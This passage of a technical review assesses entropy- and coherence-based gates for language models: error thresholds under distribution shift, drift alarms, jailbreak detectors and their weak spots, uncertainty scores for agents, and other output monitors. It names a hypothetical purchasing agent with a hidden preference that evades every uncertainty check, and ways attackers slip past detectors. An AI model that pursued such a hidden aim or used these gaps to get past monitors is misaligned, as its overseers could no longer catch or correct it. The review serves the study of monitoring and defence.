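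Marking new answers and choosing a new threshold is more direct. This requires enough marked answers and assumes that the next questions will resemble the marked ones, so the operator has to repeat it after each later change. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a series of new tasks and set a threshold for each task on 160 marked cases, with a target error rate of 10%. This worked well for requests to a digital assistant, where the gates released 45% of the smaller model's answers and 67% of the larger one's, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%.

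The gates failed on other tasks. They released no answers to the bank messages. For financial news topics, they released about 1% and 7% of the answers, of which 40% and 27% were wrong. Those error rates come from only about 5 and 22 released answers, but they are far above the target. After fine-tuning, the smaller model also exceeded the target on the familiar tasks, with an error rate of 11.6%. This result matters for anyone who updates a model, because the questions had not changed.

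### Weighted and adaptive methods

Weighted conformal methods try to reuse the old marked answers under new conditions by giving more weight to held-out questions of a kind that has become more common. Suppose 800 of 1,000 held-out questions are easy and 200 are hard. The gate releases 600 easy answers, 6 of them wrong, and 100 hard ones, 15 of them wrong, so the accepted-error rate is 3%. If half the questions in use are now hard, each easy question gets a weight of 0.625 (50/80) and each hard one a weight of 2.5 (50/20). The weighted count is 41.25 errors in 625 released answers, or 6.6%. The operator can then tighten the threshold before users see the extra errors.

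The method assumes that only the mix of questions has changed. Hard questions must still produce errors at the old rate, so a new model version breaks the assumption. The held-out set must also contain every kind of question that occurs in use, because reweighting can't make up for a subject with no marked answers. The operator also has to estimate the weights, which is harder when questions don't fall into two clear groups. Uneven weights waste data too, so the 1,000 questions in this example give about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

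Adaptive methods instead adjust the gate as results come in. Gibbs and Candès introduced one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). A simple version for an entropy gate would update the threshold after every question:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (target − error)

Here, error is 1 if the gate has just released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.1, each wrong answer released lowers the threshold by 0.095 nats and every other question raises it by 0.005, so one error cancels the increases from 19 other questions.

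This rule limits errors however the questions change. The gate releases nothing once the threshold is below zero, so the threshold can't fall below −0.095. If it starts at 0.67, it can end at most 0.765 lower, which allows 7.65 errors (0.765/0.1) beyond the 50 that the target permits in 1,000 questions. The gate therefore releases at most 57 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, even if someone chooses the questions to defeat it.

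However, as with conformal abstention, the rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of released answers. If even unanimous answers were wrong 15% of the time after a change, the gate would alternate between releasing answers and releasing none. Users would get wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, but at least 15% of the answers they received would be wrong. The rule also requires someone to find out soon after each release whether the answer was wrong. This is realistic for forecasts that events soon confirm or refute, but a gate is most useful where nobody checks the answers.

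Saeed and colleagues mention weighted and adaptive methods but did not test them.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm monitors inputs or outputs for change and needs no marked answers from the new setting. Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on streams of 200 familiar decisions followed by 200 changed ones. Most kept a running sum of how far a quantity was from its usual value, and went off when the sum crossed a limit. One instead compared how often the model chose each option with how often it had done so before. The table shows the percentage of changes each alarm detected with the 4-billion-parameter model when all of the later decisions came from the changed set.

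| What the alarm monitors | New subjects | Requests outside the listed options | Different mix of categories | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Top probability | 97 | 94 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Frequency of chosen options | 94 | 98 | 99 | 64 | 10 |

Entropy did badly, perhaps because the study normalises it, which usually means dividing it by its maximum for the number of options. If the top option has a probability of 60% and the others share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is 0.80 with four options but 0.55 with 77. The task with 77 options then looks less uncertain, even though it is harder. The study measured entropy over listed options, so semantic entropy might do better.

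A change in the mix of categories showed up only in how often the model chose each option. For example, if a news classifier starts to receive mostly sports stories, each story still looks normal and the model is as confident as before. Free-text answers have no listed options, so an operator would need to track something else, such as the share of answers on each topic.

An alarm is useful only if harmful changes affect the quantity it monitors, but some harmless changes affect it too. In these tests, changing the mix of categories didn't lower the smaller model's accuracy enough to justify an alarm, and it caused only a modest loss for the larger model in the most uneven case. Conversely, even the most sensitive method for detecting altered options raised no alarm on 36% of the streams that had them.

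Lehmann and colleagues suggest using a model's internal representation of the input to decide when to withhold an answer, because the model's confidence becomes unreliable. The distance in the table is one such signal. It detected new subjects almost every time, but because unfamiliar inputs can be easy and familiar ones hard, it was nearly useless for identifying individual wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

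After an alarm, the SHIFT-JEV system switches the gate to a stricter threshold. On general exam questions, where the models made confident errors, the smaller model exceeded the 10% target in 44% of streams with this switch, compared with 98% for a simpler gate without it. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. On the digital-assistant requests, the switch made the smaller model exceed the target in 38% of streams, up from 20%, because it withheld more answers without making the rest safer.

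### Certified abstention under shift

SHIFT-JEV certifies one threshold on familiar tasks and another on the two stand-in tasks, science questions and recognising emotions in text, then uses the lower of the two as its stricter threshold. The original design applied it only to inputs that looked unfamiliar, or after an alarm, but sorting inputs this way made little difference. Applying it to every input worked best, exceeding the 10% target in 3 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger. For the larger model, coverage on the changed sets fell from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule by analysing their results afterwards, so it needs a test on new data.

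The original design met the 5% error target on the changed sets only by withholding almost every answer. It released none of the smaller model's answers and 1.4% of the larger model's. The main cause was a shortage of marked answers. The certification data contained between 60 and 350 released answers, so the upper bound on the error rate fell below 5% only if the observed rate was below about 2% to 3%.

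The certificates assume exchangeability within each kind of task. Using the stand-in tasks to prepare for other changes assumes those changes will be no worse for the gate than the stand-ins were. For changes they had not prepared for, Saeed and colleagues offer no guarantee and report only how often the gates exceeded the target in tests.

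## Can entropy or coherence detect harmful requests and outputs?

Semantic entropy can detect some wrong answers because a model's answers tend to vary between samples when it lacks the relevant information. Whether an answer is harmful has no such link to variation. A model that has learned the lethal dose of a drug may state the same dose in all ten samples or refuse all ten times, and the entropy is zero in both cases. The earlier request for a new café name is harmless but can have the maximum entropy, so a gate that blocks high-entropy outputs would block the café names and allow the lethal dose.

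Detectors therefore rely on side effects of harmful requests. Most of them target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. They depend on such a prompt containing improbable text, disrupting the model's usual behavior, or giving inconsistent results when someone changes or rewrites it.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores the user's prompt before the model answers. A language model computes the probability of each token, and the filter blocks the prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. Suppose a user writes 20 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 and pastes in a licence key of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. Perplexity is based on an average of logarithms, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 10,000), or about 447. A filter with a threshold of 200 would block this harmless prompt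 along with any jailbreak that contains equally improbable text.

A perplexity filter would miss most harmful requests written in ordinary prose. A request for help stalking a former partner can use common words in a common order, so its perplexity may be no higher than a request for help finding an old school friend. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing a survey of attacks and defences, that these filters fail against polished prompts.

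*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a perplexity filter could identify which of 161 harmful prompts had got past the target model's refusals. The filter caught 13 of 74 successful attacks on a Llama 2 model, with 2 false alarms, and 40 of 65 on a Gemma 2 model, with 20 false alarms (counts calculated from the reported rates). Sleem and colleagues chose a threshold that gave fairly high accuracy, and they report that the results depended heavily on it.

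### Does a jailbreak unsettle the model?

Rubenbauer and colleagues built a detector called SENTRY that scores the answer instead of the prompt. They reason that a safety-trained model predicts its words with high confidence both when it answers an ordinary question and when it refuses a plainly harmful one. A jailbreak pushes the model towards an answer with little precedent in its training, so its confidence should be lower.

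The model writes the first ten tokens of its answer, taking the most probable token each time. If they contain a stock refusal phrase, SENTRY treats the attack as failed. Otherwise it computes

score = −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of a token and wᵢ is the token's share of the answer's total importance. To measure importance, a program removes the token and checks how much the meaning of the sentence changes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and the middle one has 80% of the importance. The score is 0.58, compared with 0.30 for a plain average. (Rubenbauer and colleagues call this entropy, but it is a weighted form of the negative log-likelihood.)

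The table shows average scores for 50 prompts of each kind, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of scores. The last two columns show how often the model answered instead of refusing, according to a keyword search.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Plainly harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
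| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |

The assumption holds for the Llama models, where jailbreaks score about three times as high as harmless prompts. It fails for Vicuna, whose answers to jailbreaks score slightly lower than its answers to harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training. Mistral apparently answered most of the plainly harmful prompts, yet its score for them is almost the same as for harmless ones. The keyword search probably counts some of Mistral's and Vicuna's refusals as answers, because neither model has a fixed refusal phrase. Even so, the pattern suggests that the score rises when a request conflicts with the model's training, so it would not flag harmful requests that the model wasn't trained to refuse.

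Ten tokens may also be too few for models that reason before answering. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the middle half of the jailbreak scores were all 0.81, which suggests that those answers began with the same ten tokens. The score would then reflect a standard opening, not the request.

SENTRY's threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it by design. With Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught all 50 jailbreaks. Its precision of 0.72 implies about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts, while an unweighted average gave about 44. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. Trained safety classifiers don't come with a guaranteed false-alarm rate either, according to Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*.

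SENTRY also needs log-probabilities, which many APIs don't return for reasoning models, and it assumes attackers don't write prompts to keep the score low.

### When refusals are too consistent

Scores based on several samples have a related problem. *The Consistency Confound: Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection* (2025) reports a negative result for detecting jailbreaks with semantic entropy. The likely reason is that well-trained refusals are consistent. If a model refuses a harmful prompt in all ten samples, the prompt scores lower than many harmless questions. Better safety training would make refusals more uniform and so lower the scores of the prompts the detector should flag. The score of 0.01 for Llama 2's refusals in the SENTRY tests shows the same effect with a different measure.

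When an entropy threshold misses a harmful prompt that the model refuses, the miss does no direct harm, though it matters to an operator who wants to find users who keep trying. Missing a jailbreak that works every time is more serious, and the threshold would miss it because ten harmful answers with the same meaning score as low as ten refusals.

An AI system did most of the work on this paper. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026), who built the system, rate the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI, with more human input into the hypothesis. The other three papers they attempted were never completed. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted this one after reviews by three language models and one person. The human reviewer considered it technically sound but noted that most of its comparisons were with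 simple baselines. One of the AI reviewers noted that its version of semantic entropy differs from the standard one. The paper is some evidence that this failure occurs, but it can't establish how common the failure is across models and detectors.

### Comparing answers and rewritten requests

Sleem and colleagues tested inconsistency as a signal by making small changes to each prompt and comparing the model's answers. They expected more variation when a jailbreak had succeeded, since a small change might bring back the refusal. Comparing sentence embeddings barely separated successful attacks from failed ones, perhaps because embeddings can miss the difference between "I can help" and "I can't help". NegBLEURT, a similarity score sensitive to negation, did better, but the two groups still overlapped. Their hypothesis also implies that a prompt that always succeeds will produce consistent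 answers, so this signal would miss the most reliable attacks.

The finished detector, NegBLEURT Forest, instead compares an answer with about 50 stock refusals. It extracts the sentence that most resembles a refusal or an apology and measures how close it is to those examples. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds outliers, then tests whether the sentence belongs among them. The reported rates imply that the detector caught all 74 successful attacks on the Llama 2 model, with 17 false alarms, and all 65 on the Gemma 2 model, with 16 false alarms.

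A helpful answer to a harmless question doesn't resemble a refusal either, so the detector would probably flag it too. All 161 test prompts were harmful, so the test didn't measure how often this would happen. The method is best used to check whether the model refused a request that something else has already identified as harmful.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the consistency of the request itself. A language model breaks the request into a structured list of its parts, and the system then rewrites the request from that list alone. It compares the rewrite with the original and blocks the request if important content has disappeared or become vague. The idea is that a request worded to hide its purpose loses more in this process than a straightforward one.

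A plainly harmful request can keep its meaning through the rewriting and so pass the consistency check. DoubtProbe therefore has a second branch, in which a language model judges the original request directly. The system blocks the request if either branch flags it. The table shows results with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| | No defence | Consistency check alone | Direct judgement alone | Both |
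|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of nine test sets | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Successful attacks, code-like prompts | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks, role-play in fluent prose | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The consistency check stopped almost all the code-like attacks but had almost no effect on role-play attacks written in fluent prose, which perplexity filters also handle poorly. Direct judgement worked better on average than the consistency check, and combining the two worked better than either alone. A prompted language model judges the comparison, so the system produces no numerical coherence score on which an operator could set a threshold.

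Those tests used fixed prompts. Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attackers that could revise their prompts in response to the defended system. The attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals.

### Entropy inside the network

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy while a model processes the prompt, before it generates any output. They tested 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. These models process each token in 28 to 36 successive layers and normally compute next-token probabilities only after the last one. A technique called the logit lens applies this final computation to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a rough next-token distribution, from which entropy can be calculated, for each prompt token at each chosen layer.

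Suppose the entropies for four tokens are 5.0, 4.0, 4.5 and 3.0. Their average is 4.1, and it would be the same in any order. Two other scores measure the trend. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in a given direction, here two of three downwards, or 0.67. Kendall's τ compares every pair of tokens:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs

One pair rises and five fall, so τ is −4/6, or −0.67.

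The study compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the six pairings, with harmful prompts taking the place of wrong answers. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through the network.

| Score | Layer | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | Middle | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy | Last tested | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
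| Monotonicity | Middle | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity | Last tested | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.567 |
| Kendall's τ | Middle | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's τ | Last tested | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend across tokens is an informative signal, strongest in the middle layers of the network, and that average entropy is a comparatively weak one. At the last layer, the trend signal is much weaker for Gemma but only slightly weaker for Qwen3. Average entropy is the weaker signal mainly in the middle layers. At the last layer, it does about as well as the trend scores for Qwen3 and better for Llama. The figures for average entropy may be too favourable, though, because the detailed tables they come from contain no value below 0.5, which suggests that each score was counted in whichever direction separates the prompts better.

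The direction of the trend also differs between models. In harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall across tokens for Llama and Qwen3 but rise for Gemma. The method needs no training, but an operator would need examples of harmful and harmless prompts to learn which direction suggests harm in a given model.

The results reversed when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues used the harmless part of JailbreakBench, which includes requests such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." The average AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 for Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 for Qwen3, and from 0.759 to 0.436 for Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues infer that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful.

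They present this as a diagnostic finding rather than a failure, since most everyday requests don't resemble harmful ones. But a filter has to get borderline requests right to be useful. A nurse who asks about medical waste needs an answer, and this score would probably rank the question above many harmful ones.

The high AUROCs on the main sets may also come partly from superficial differences. For Llama, the highest token entropy at the very first layer, where the model has done little processing, had an AUROC of 0.930. This suggests that the harmful and harmless sets differ in features such as length or vocabulary. The study leaves testing simple scores based on those features to future work.

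The study labels only the prompts and doesn't check whether the model would have complied, so a high AUROC isn't evidence that the score predicts harmful answers. The Llama and Gemma versions were also pretrained models without instruction or safety training. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that safety-trained, larger or reasoning models may behave differently.

### Attention entropy as a control signal

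*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of a model's attention. At each step, the model gives earlier tokens weights that determine how much each one influences the next computation. These weights add up to 1, so they have an entropy, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight and high when many tokens share it. Dang and colleagues write that this entropy alone isn't a reliable sign of risk, because harmless prompts can produce broad attention and malicious ones can produce concentrated attention.

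TERM therefore compares attention entropy as the model writes each answer with the entropy at the end of that answer's prompt. If the entropy is 0.60 for the prompt and 0.68 during the answer, and the system allows for a normal increase of 0.02, the excess is 0.06. TERM scales this excess and accumulates the result over successive tokens. The larger and more persistent the increase, the more TERM weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the model's activations. TERM is not a gate, because it alters how the model writes the answer instead of deciding whether to release it.

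Dang and colleagues tested the defence on a Llama 3.1 model. The share of jailbreak attempts that failed rose from 38% to 97%, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, the defence still stopped 94% of attacks, but the model refused 78% of the harmless requests. Without accumulation over time, it refused 83% of them. The uncorrected signal evidently responds to harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

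Dang and colleagues also report that attention entropy separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly at the best layers, but the harmless prompts were grade-school maths problems. These differ from harmful requests in subject, vocabulary and form, so the result is little evidence of how well attention entropy would separate borderline cases. Even with the corrections, harmless answers can produce sustained increases, and Dang and colleagues describe the accumulated signal as a way to control the intervention, "not a label of harmfulness". The benefit also varies between models. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of attacks that failed rose only from 67% to 68%.

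## Do the scores work for agents that take actions?

Scores designed for answers run into problems when an agent's output is a tool call, a code edit or one step in a long task. Two different actions can be equally good, such as two database queries that return the same rows. Mistakes carry forward, because the agent reads its own earlier steps before choosing the next one. Some steps, such as sending an email, are also irreversible.

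Tool results also add uncertainty that the model's probabilities don't show. Suppose an airline's database wrongly lists a seat as free. The agent reads the record and decides to book the seat in all ten samples, so the entropy is zero, but the booking will fail. Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum:

U(task) = U(request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(resultᵢ)]

Here each action and result depends on what came before it. The entropy of the agent's next action covers only the first term in the brackets.

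*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* sorts 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method, and the stage of the agent's work. Its five sources call for different responses, and a single entropy value doesn't show which source is present. The agent should ask the user if the request is unclear and look up any fact it lacks. If a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. If an earlier step was wrong, the agent needs to go back. If several agents have copied one another's mistake, their agreement should count for less.

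### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate checks every step and wrongly stops 2% of correct ones. If these false alarms are independent, the gate interrupts 64% of 50-step tasks that contain no mistakes (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). False alarms may cluster, for example when an unusual file makes ten steps in a row look suspicious. Fewer tasks would then have a false alarm, but the average would still be one per 50 correct steps.

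To interrupt only 5% of faultless 50-step tasks, the gate could stop only about 0.1% of correct steps. With an AUROC of 0.79 and the bell-shaped scores assumed earlier, it would then catch about 3% of wrong steps, compared with 18% for a gate that stops 2% of correct steps.

You also can't infer much about the whole task from accurate confidence in each step. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 61% if errors are independent. But it could be as high as 99% if all the errors fall in the same few runs, or as low as 50% if no run has more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compared the independent-error estimate with actual results in a simulated household, where an agent finds and moves objects. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step by then, but 62% had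 none.

### Comparing actions by their effects

The entailment models used for semantic entropy can't determine whether two database queries return the same rows. Identical calls can also have different effects if the database has changed in between. For code edits, a program can apply each version to a copy of the software and group the versions that pass the same tests. But two edits can pass all the tests and still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover.

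Bouchard and Chauhan compared several ways to measure agreement between complete runs. They used five models, most of them small, and 478 tasks, including customer-service requests to an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each model did each task once at temperature zero, and the benchmark marked the run as a success or failure. Three more runs at temperature 0.7 showed how much the model's behaviour varied.

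The simplest method compares closing messages. It can miss a serious difference, since two agents can both write "Your refund is on its way" when only one has issued the refund. Another method compares the sets of tools used. If one run looks up a booking, cancels it and refunds the customer, and another also checks the refund policy, they share three of four tools and the agreement is 0.75. But it ignores the details of each call, so a refund to the wrong customer counts as a match. The third method has a language model read two transcripts and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Of the pairs it called equivalent, 88% were equivalent according to the final state of the database, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

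The table shows how well each family of scores separated successful runs from failed ones. The averages use the best score in each family for every combination of model and dataset.

| What the score uses | Scores to choose from | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | At least 12 | 0.628 |
| The agent's judgement of its own run | 2 | 0.691 |
| Agreement in tools used | 4 | 0.705 |
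| Agreement in closing messages | 1 | 0.603 |
| Agreement in judged outcomes | 1 | 0.686 |

Picking the best score in each family after seeing the results favours families with many scores. The token-probability family had the most scores, but its best one still came second to last, at 0.628. The judged-outcome score reached 0.686 without this advantage. An operator who had to choose a token-probability score in advance would probably get less than 0.628.

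The agreement scores are also hard to use in a live gate because they need three more complete runs. A benchmark can reset its database after each run, but a company can't pay a supplier four times to check whether the agent is consistent, so it would need a realistic copy of its systems to test on. A gate could instead keep the conversation so far and resample only the next action, but when Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588.

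### Mean, worst step or last step?

The scores for each step still have to be combined into one score for the task. Using the mean or the worst step's score has the same weaknesses as using the mean or maximum token entropy in a long answer. If only the last step's score is used, it may come after the agent has already caused harm.

The table shows the AUROC of one score, the probability of the tokens in each action, for Qwen3.5-9B in the same study. The first column covers general tool-use tasks.

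| Step used | Tool use | Airline | Phone company | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Worst | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

On the phone-company tasks, the AUROC ranges from 0.23 to 0.73 depending on how the steps' scores are combined. Using the worst step's score seems safest for this model, but it gave an AUROC of only 0.36 on the same tasks for another model, MiniMax-M3. Across all the token-probability scores and methods of combining them, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Some of this is noise, because the datasets are small, but 21 were below 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

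Oh and colleagues found similar results in a pilot test with two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. They averaged token-based scores and stated confidence over each run, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

The agent's own judgement was more useful on some tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the agent its transcript up to its final action and asked whether it had succeeded, a version of P(True). The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on the general tool-use tasks, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. They warn that an untested score used as a safety gate could give false assurance.

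### Does confidence track success during a task?

Those scores all describe finished runs, but a gate has to decide while the task is still running. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore proposes trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE). At each step, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. The measure applies ordinary ECE to these forecasts, using task success instead of answer correctness.

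The paper tests this on HotpotQA, where the agent has up to six steps to search for documents and answer a question, and on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where it has up to 50. The gap in the table is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
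|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 66% | 72% | 51% | 32% |
| Average number of steps | 3.2 | 2.7 | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Gap at early steps (points) | −10 | +25 | −12 | +30 |
| Gap at late steps (points) | +29 | +61 | +42 | +83 |

All four became more overconfident as the runs went on. (The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts.) This is probably because successful runs finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing, and the agents don't adjust their forecasts for this. A single figure for all steps can hide the change. For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating all the forecasts together lowered the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late forecasts stayed about as overconfident as before.

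The paper also compares the forecasts with a simple baseline, the number of steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the agents' forecasts. These figures pool forecasts from all steps. The step number can't distinguish two runs that are both at step 20, so a gate based on it would be a time limit. Pooling may also explain part of Llama's 0.293. If confidence rises during a run, it is highest at late steps, when most of the remaining runs are failing. On HotpotQA, where runs were short, the forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number for Qwen and clearly better for Gemini.

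ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that can compute how far each step leaves the agent from its goal, so we can see when a run went wrong. In runs with a mistake, the first mistake came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, Qwen's stated confidence in its action averaged 0.86 and Llama's averaged 0.84. Llama's average across its steps, calculated from the paper's other figures, was also about 0.84, so its stated confidence gave almost no warning.

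The agents regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. The paper attributes this to the steps spent repairing the damage. Task difficulty may also explain some of the failures, since harder tasks would produce more mistakes and more failures. These experiments tested stated confidence and the product of step confidences, so they don't show how well semantic entropy would work.

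### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, an earlier method for deciding when a robot should stop and ask a person for help. A language model scores several possible next actions, and the robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold, which the operator sets using test cases with known right actions. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

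Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a user asks for "the bowl" when there are two on the table. If the metal bowl scores 0.55 and the plastic one 0.40, both stay in the set of possible actions and the robot asks which one the user wants. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.08, only the metal bowl stays in the set and the robot picks it up. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, so if the test cases and later cases are exchangeable, the set contains the right action at least as often as the operator specified, such as 95% of the time. The robot can still act wrongly without asking if the only action in the set is wrong, but these errors fall within the remaining 5%.

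In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the task-completion rates users specified, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people give the right help when the robot asks. It also doesn't cover errors in the robot's perception or movement, so a robot that mistakes a plastic bowl for a metal one can proceed without asking.

Long tasks weaken such guarantees. If each of ten steps has its own 95% guarantee, the guarantee for all ten is only 50%, because the ten 5% risks can add up. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes later work that avoids this by setting the thresholds for several stages jointly. It also describes a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and others in which robotic agents often went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do.

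### Where to place the gate

A gate that wrongly stops 2% of correct steps interrupts 64% of faultless 50-step tasks if it checks every step, but only 6% if it checks just the 3 steps that are irreversible. Checking only those steps also puts the checks where mistakes do the most harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adopts a more precise rule from Zhang and others, under which the system should intervene when the expected result of intervening exceeds the expected result of continuing by more than the burden of the intervention.

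Suppose a human review costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes, and two actions each have a 5% chance of being wrong. One opens a file, and a mistake wastes $1 of time. The other pays $10,000 to a supplier, and a mistake loses all of it. Reviewing the first prevents an average loss of 4 cents, and reviewing the second prevents an average loss of $400. A gate with one threshold for both would treat them the same.

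Reviewing the payment is worth the cost whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.06%. None of the scores tested on agents comes close to identifying payments with a risk that low, so it makes more sense to review every large payment, whatever its score. An operator can also remove the agent's permission to make such payments. The score is more useful for actions with moderate costs, where reviewing everything would be too expensive.

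Checking only irreversible steps can miss a mistake made much earlier. Suppose an agent has to close the account of a customer named Maria Silva, finds two customers with that name, and picks the wrong one at step 5. By step 40, its history contains only the wrong customer's records, so it may choose the wrong account in all ten samples. A check at step 5 would have had a better chance of catching the mistake, because the samples might have been split between the two customers. Before the account is closed, a new search based on the original request could still find the second Maria Silva, but another sample from the same history probably wouldn't.

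### An agent with the wrong aim

Suppose training has taught a purchasing agent to favour one supplier regardless of price. In every run it compares the offers, picks that supplier and places the order. The entropy is zero, the agent uses the same tools, and a judge finds the same outcome each time. If the agent assesses its own run by the same preference, P(True) will be high as well. Placing the gate before the order doesn't help, because the agent shows no uncertainty at any step.

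An agent can fail consistently even without a wrong aim. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the phone-company tasks, and the judged-outcome score had an AUROC of 0.34 on them. Runs that agreed with each other were more likely to have failed, though this result rests on only 12 successes. Hägele and colleagues found that failures were less consistent in longer runs, but this was on tasks where they believed training had taught the right goal.

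None of these agent studies tested a model trained to pursue a wrong aim. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might detect the preference if the agent writes it down. Comparing the order with the other offers could reveal the preference even if the agent doesn't write it down, because the comparison uses prices instead of the agent's confidence.

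## How do these gates compare with other output monitors?

Entropy and coherence gates measure how uncertain or incoherent a model's output is. Other monitors check the output's content, compare it with outside sources, or examine the model's activations or written reasoning. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it needs | Cost per output | What it tends to miss |
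|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or coherence gate | Token probabilities or repeated answers | Marked answers to set the threshold | From almost nothing to ten or more extra answers | Confident errors; harmful text the model writes consistently |
| Trained content classifier | Prompt and answer | Many labelled examples of the harm | A run of a smaller model | Harms it wasn't trained on; false facts |
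| Judge model | Prompt and answer | Written instructions and a capable model | At least one more model call | Errors the judge shares |
| Retrieval check | Claims and outside sources | A search engine or database | Several searches and calls per claim | Claims that the sources get wrong or don't cover |
| Probe | Activations | Access to activations; usually labelled examples | Almost nothing after training | Cases unlike its training examples |
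| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | Access to that reasoning | A model call on a long text | Aims the model doesn't write down |

### Trained content classifiers

A content classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise a particular kind of material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model writes, the classifier reads the answer together with its prompt, because attackers can disguise an output to look harmless by itself.

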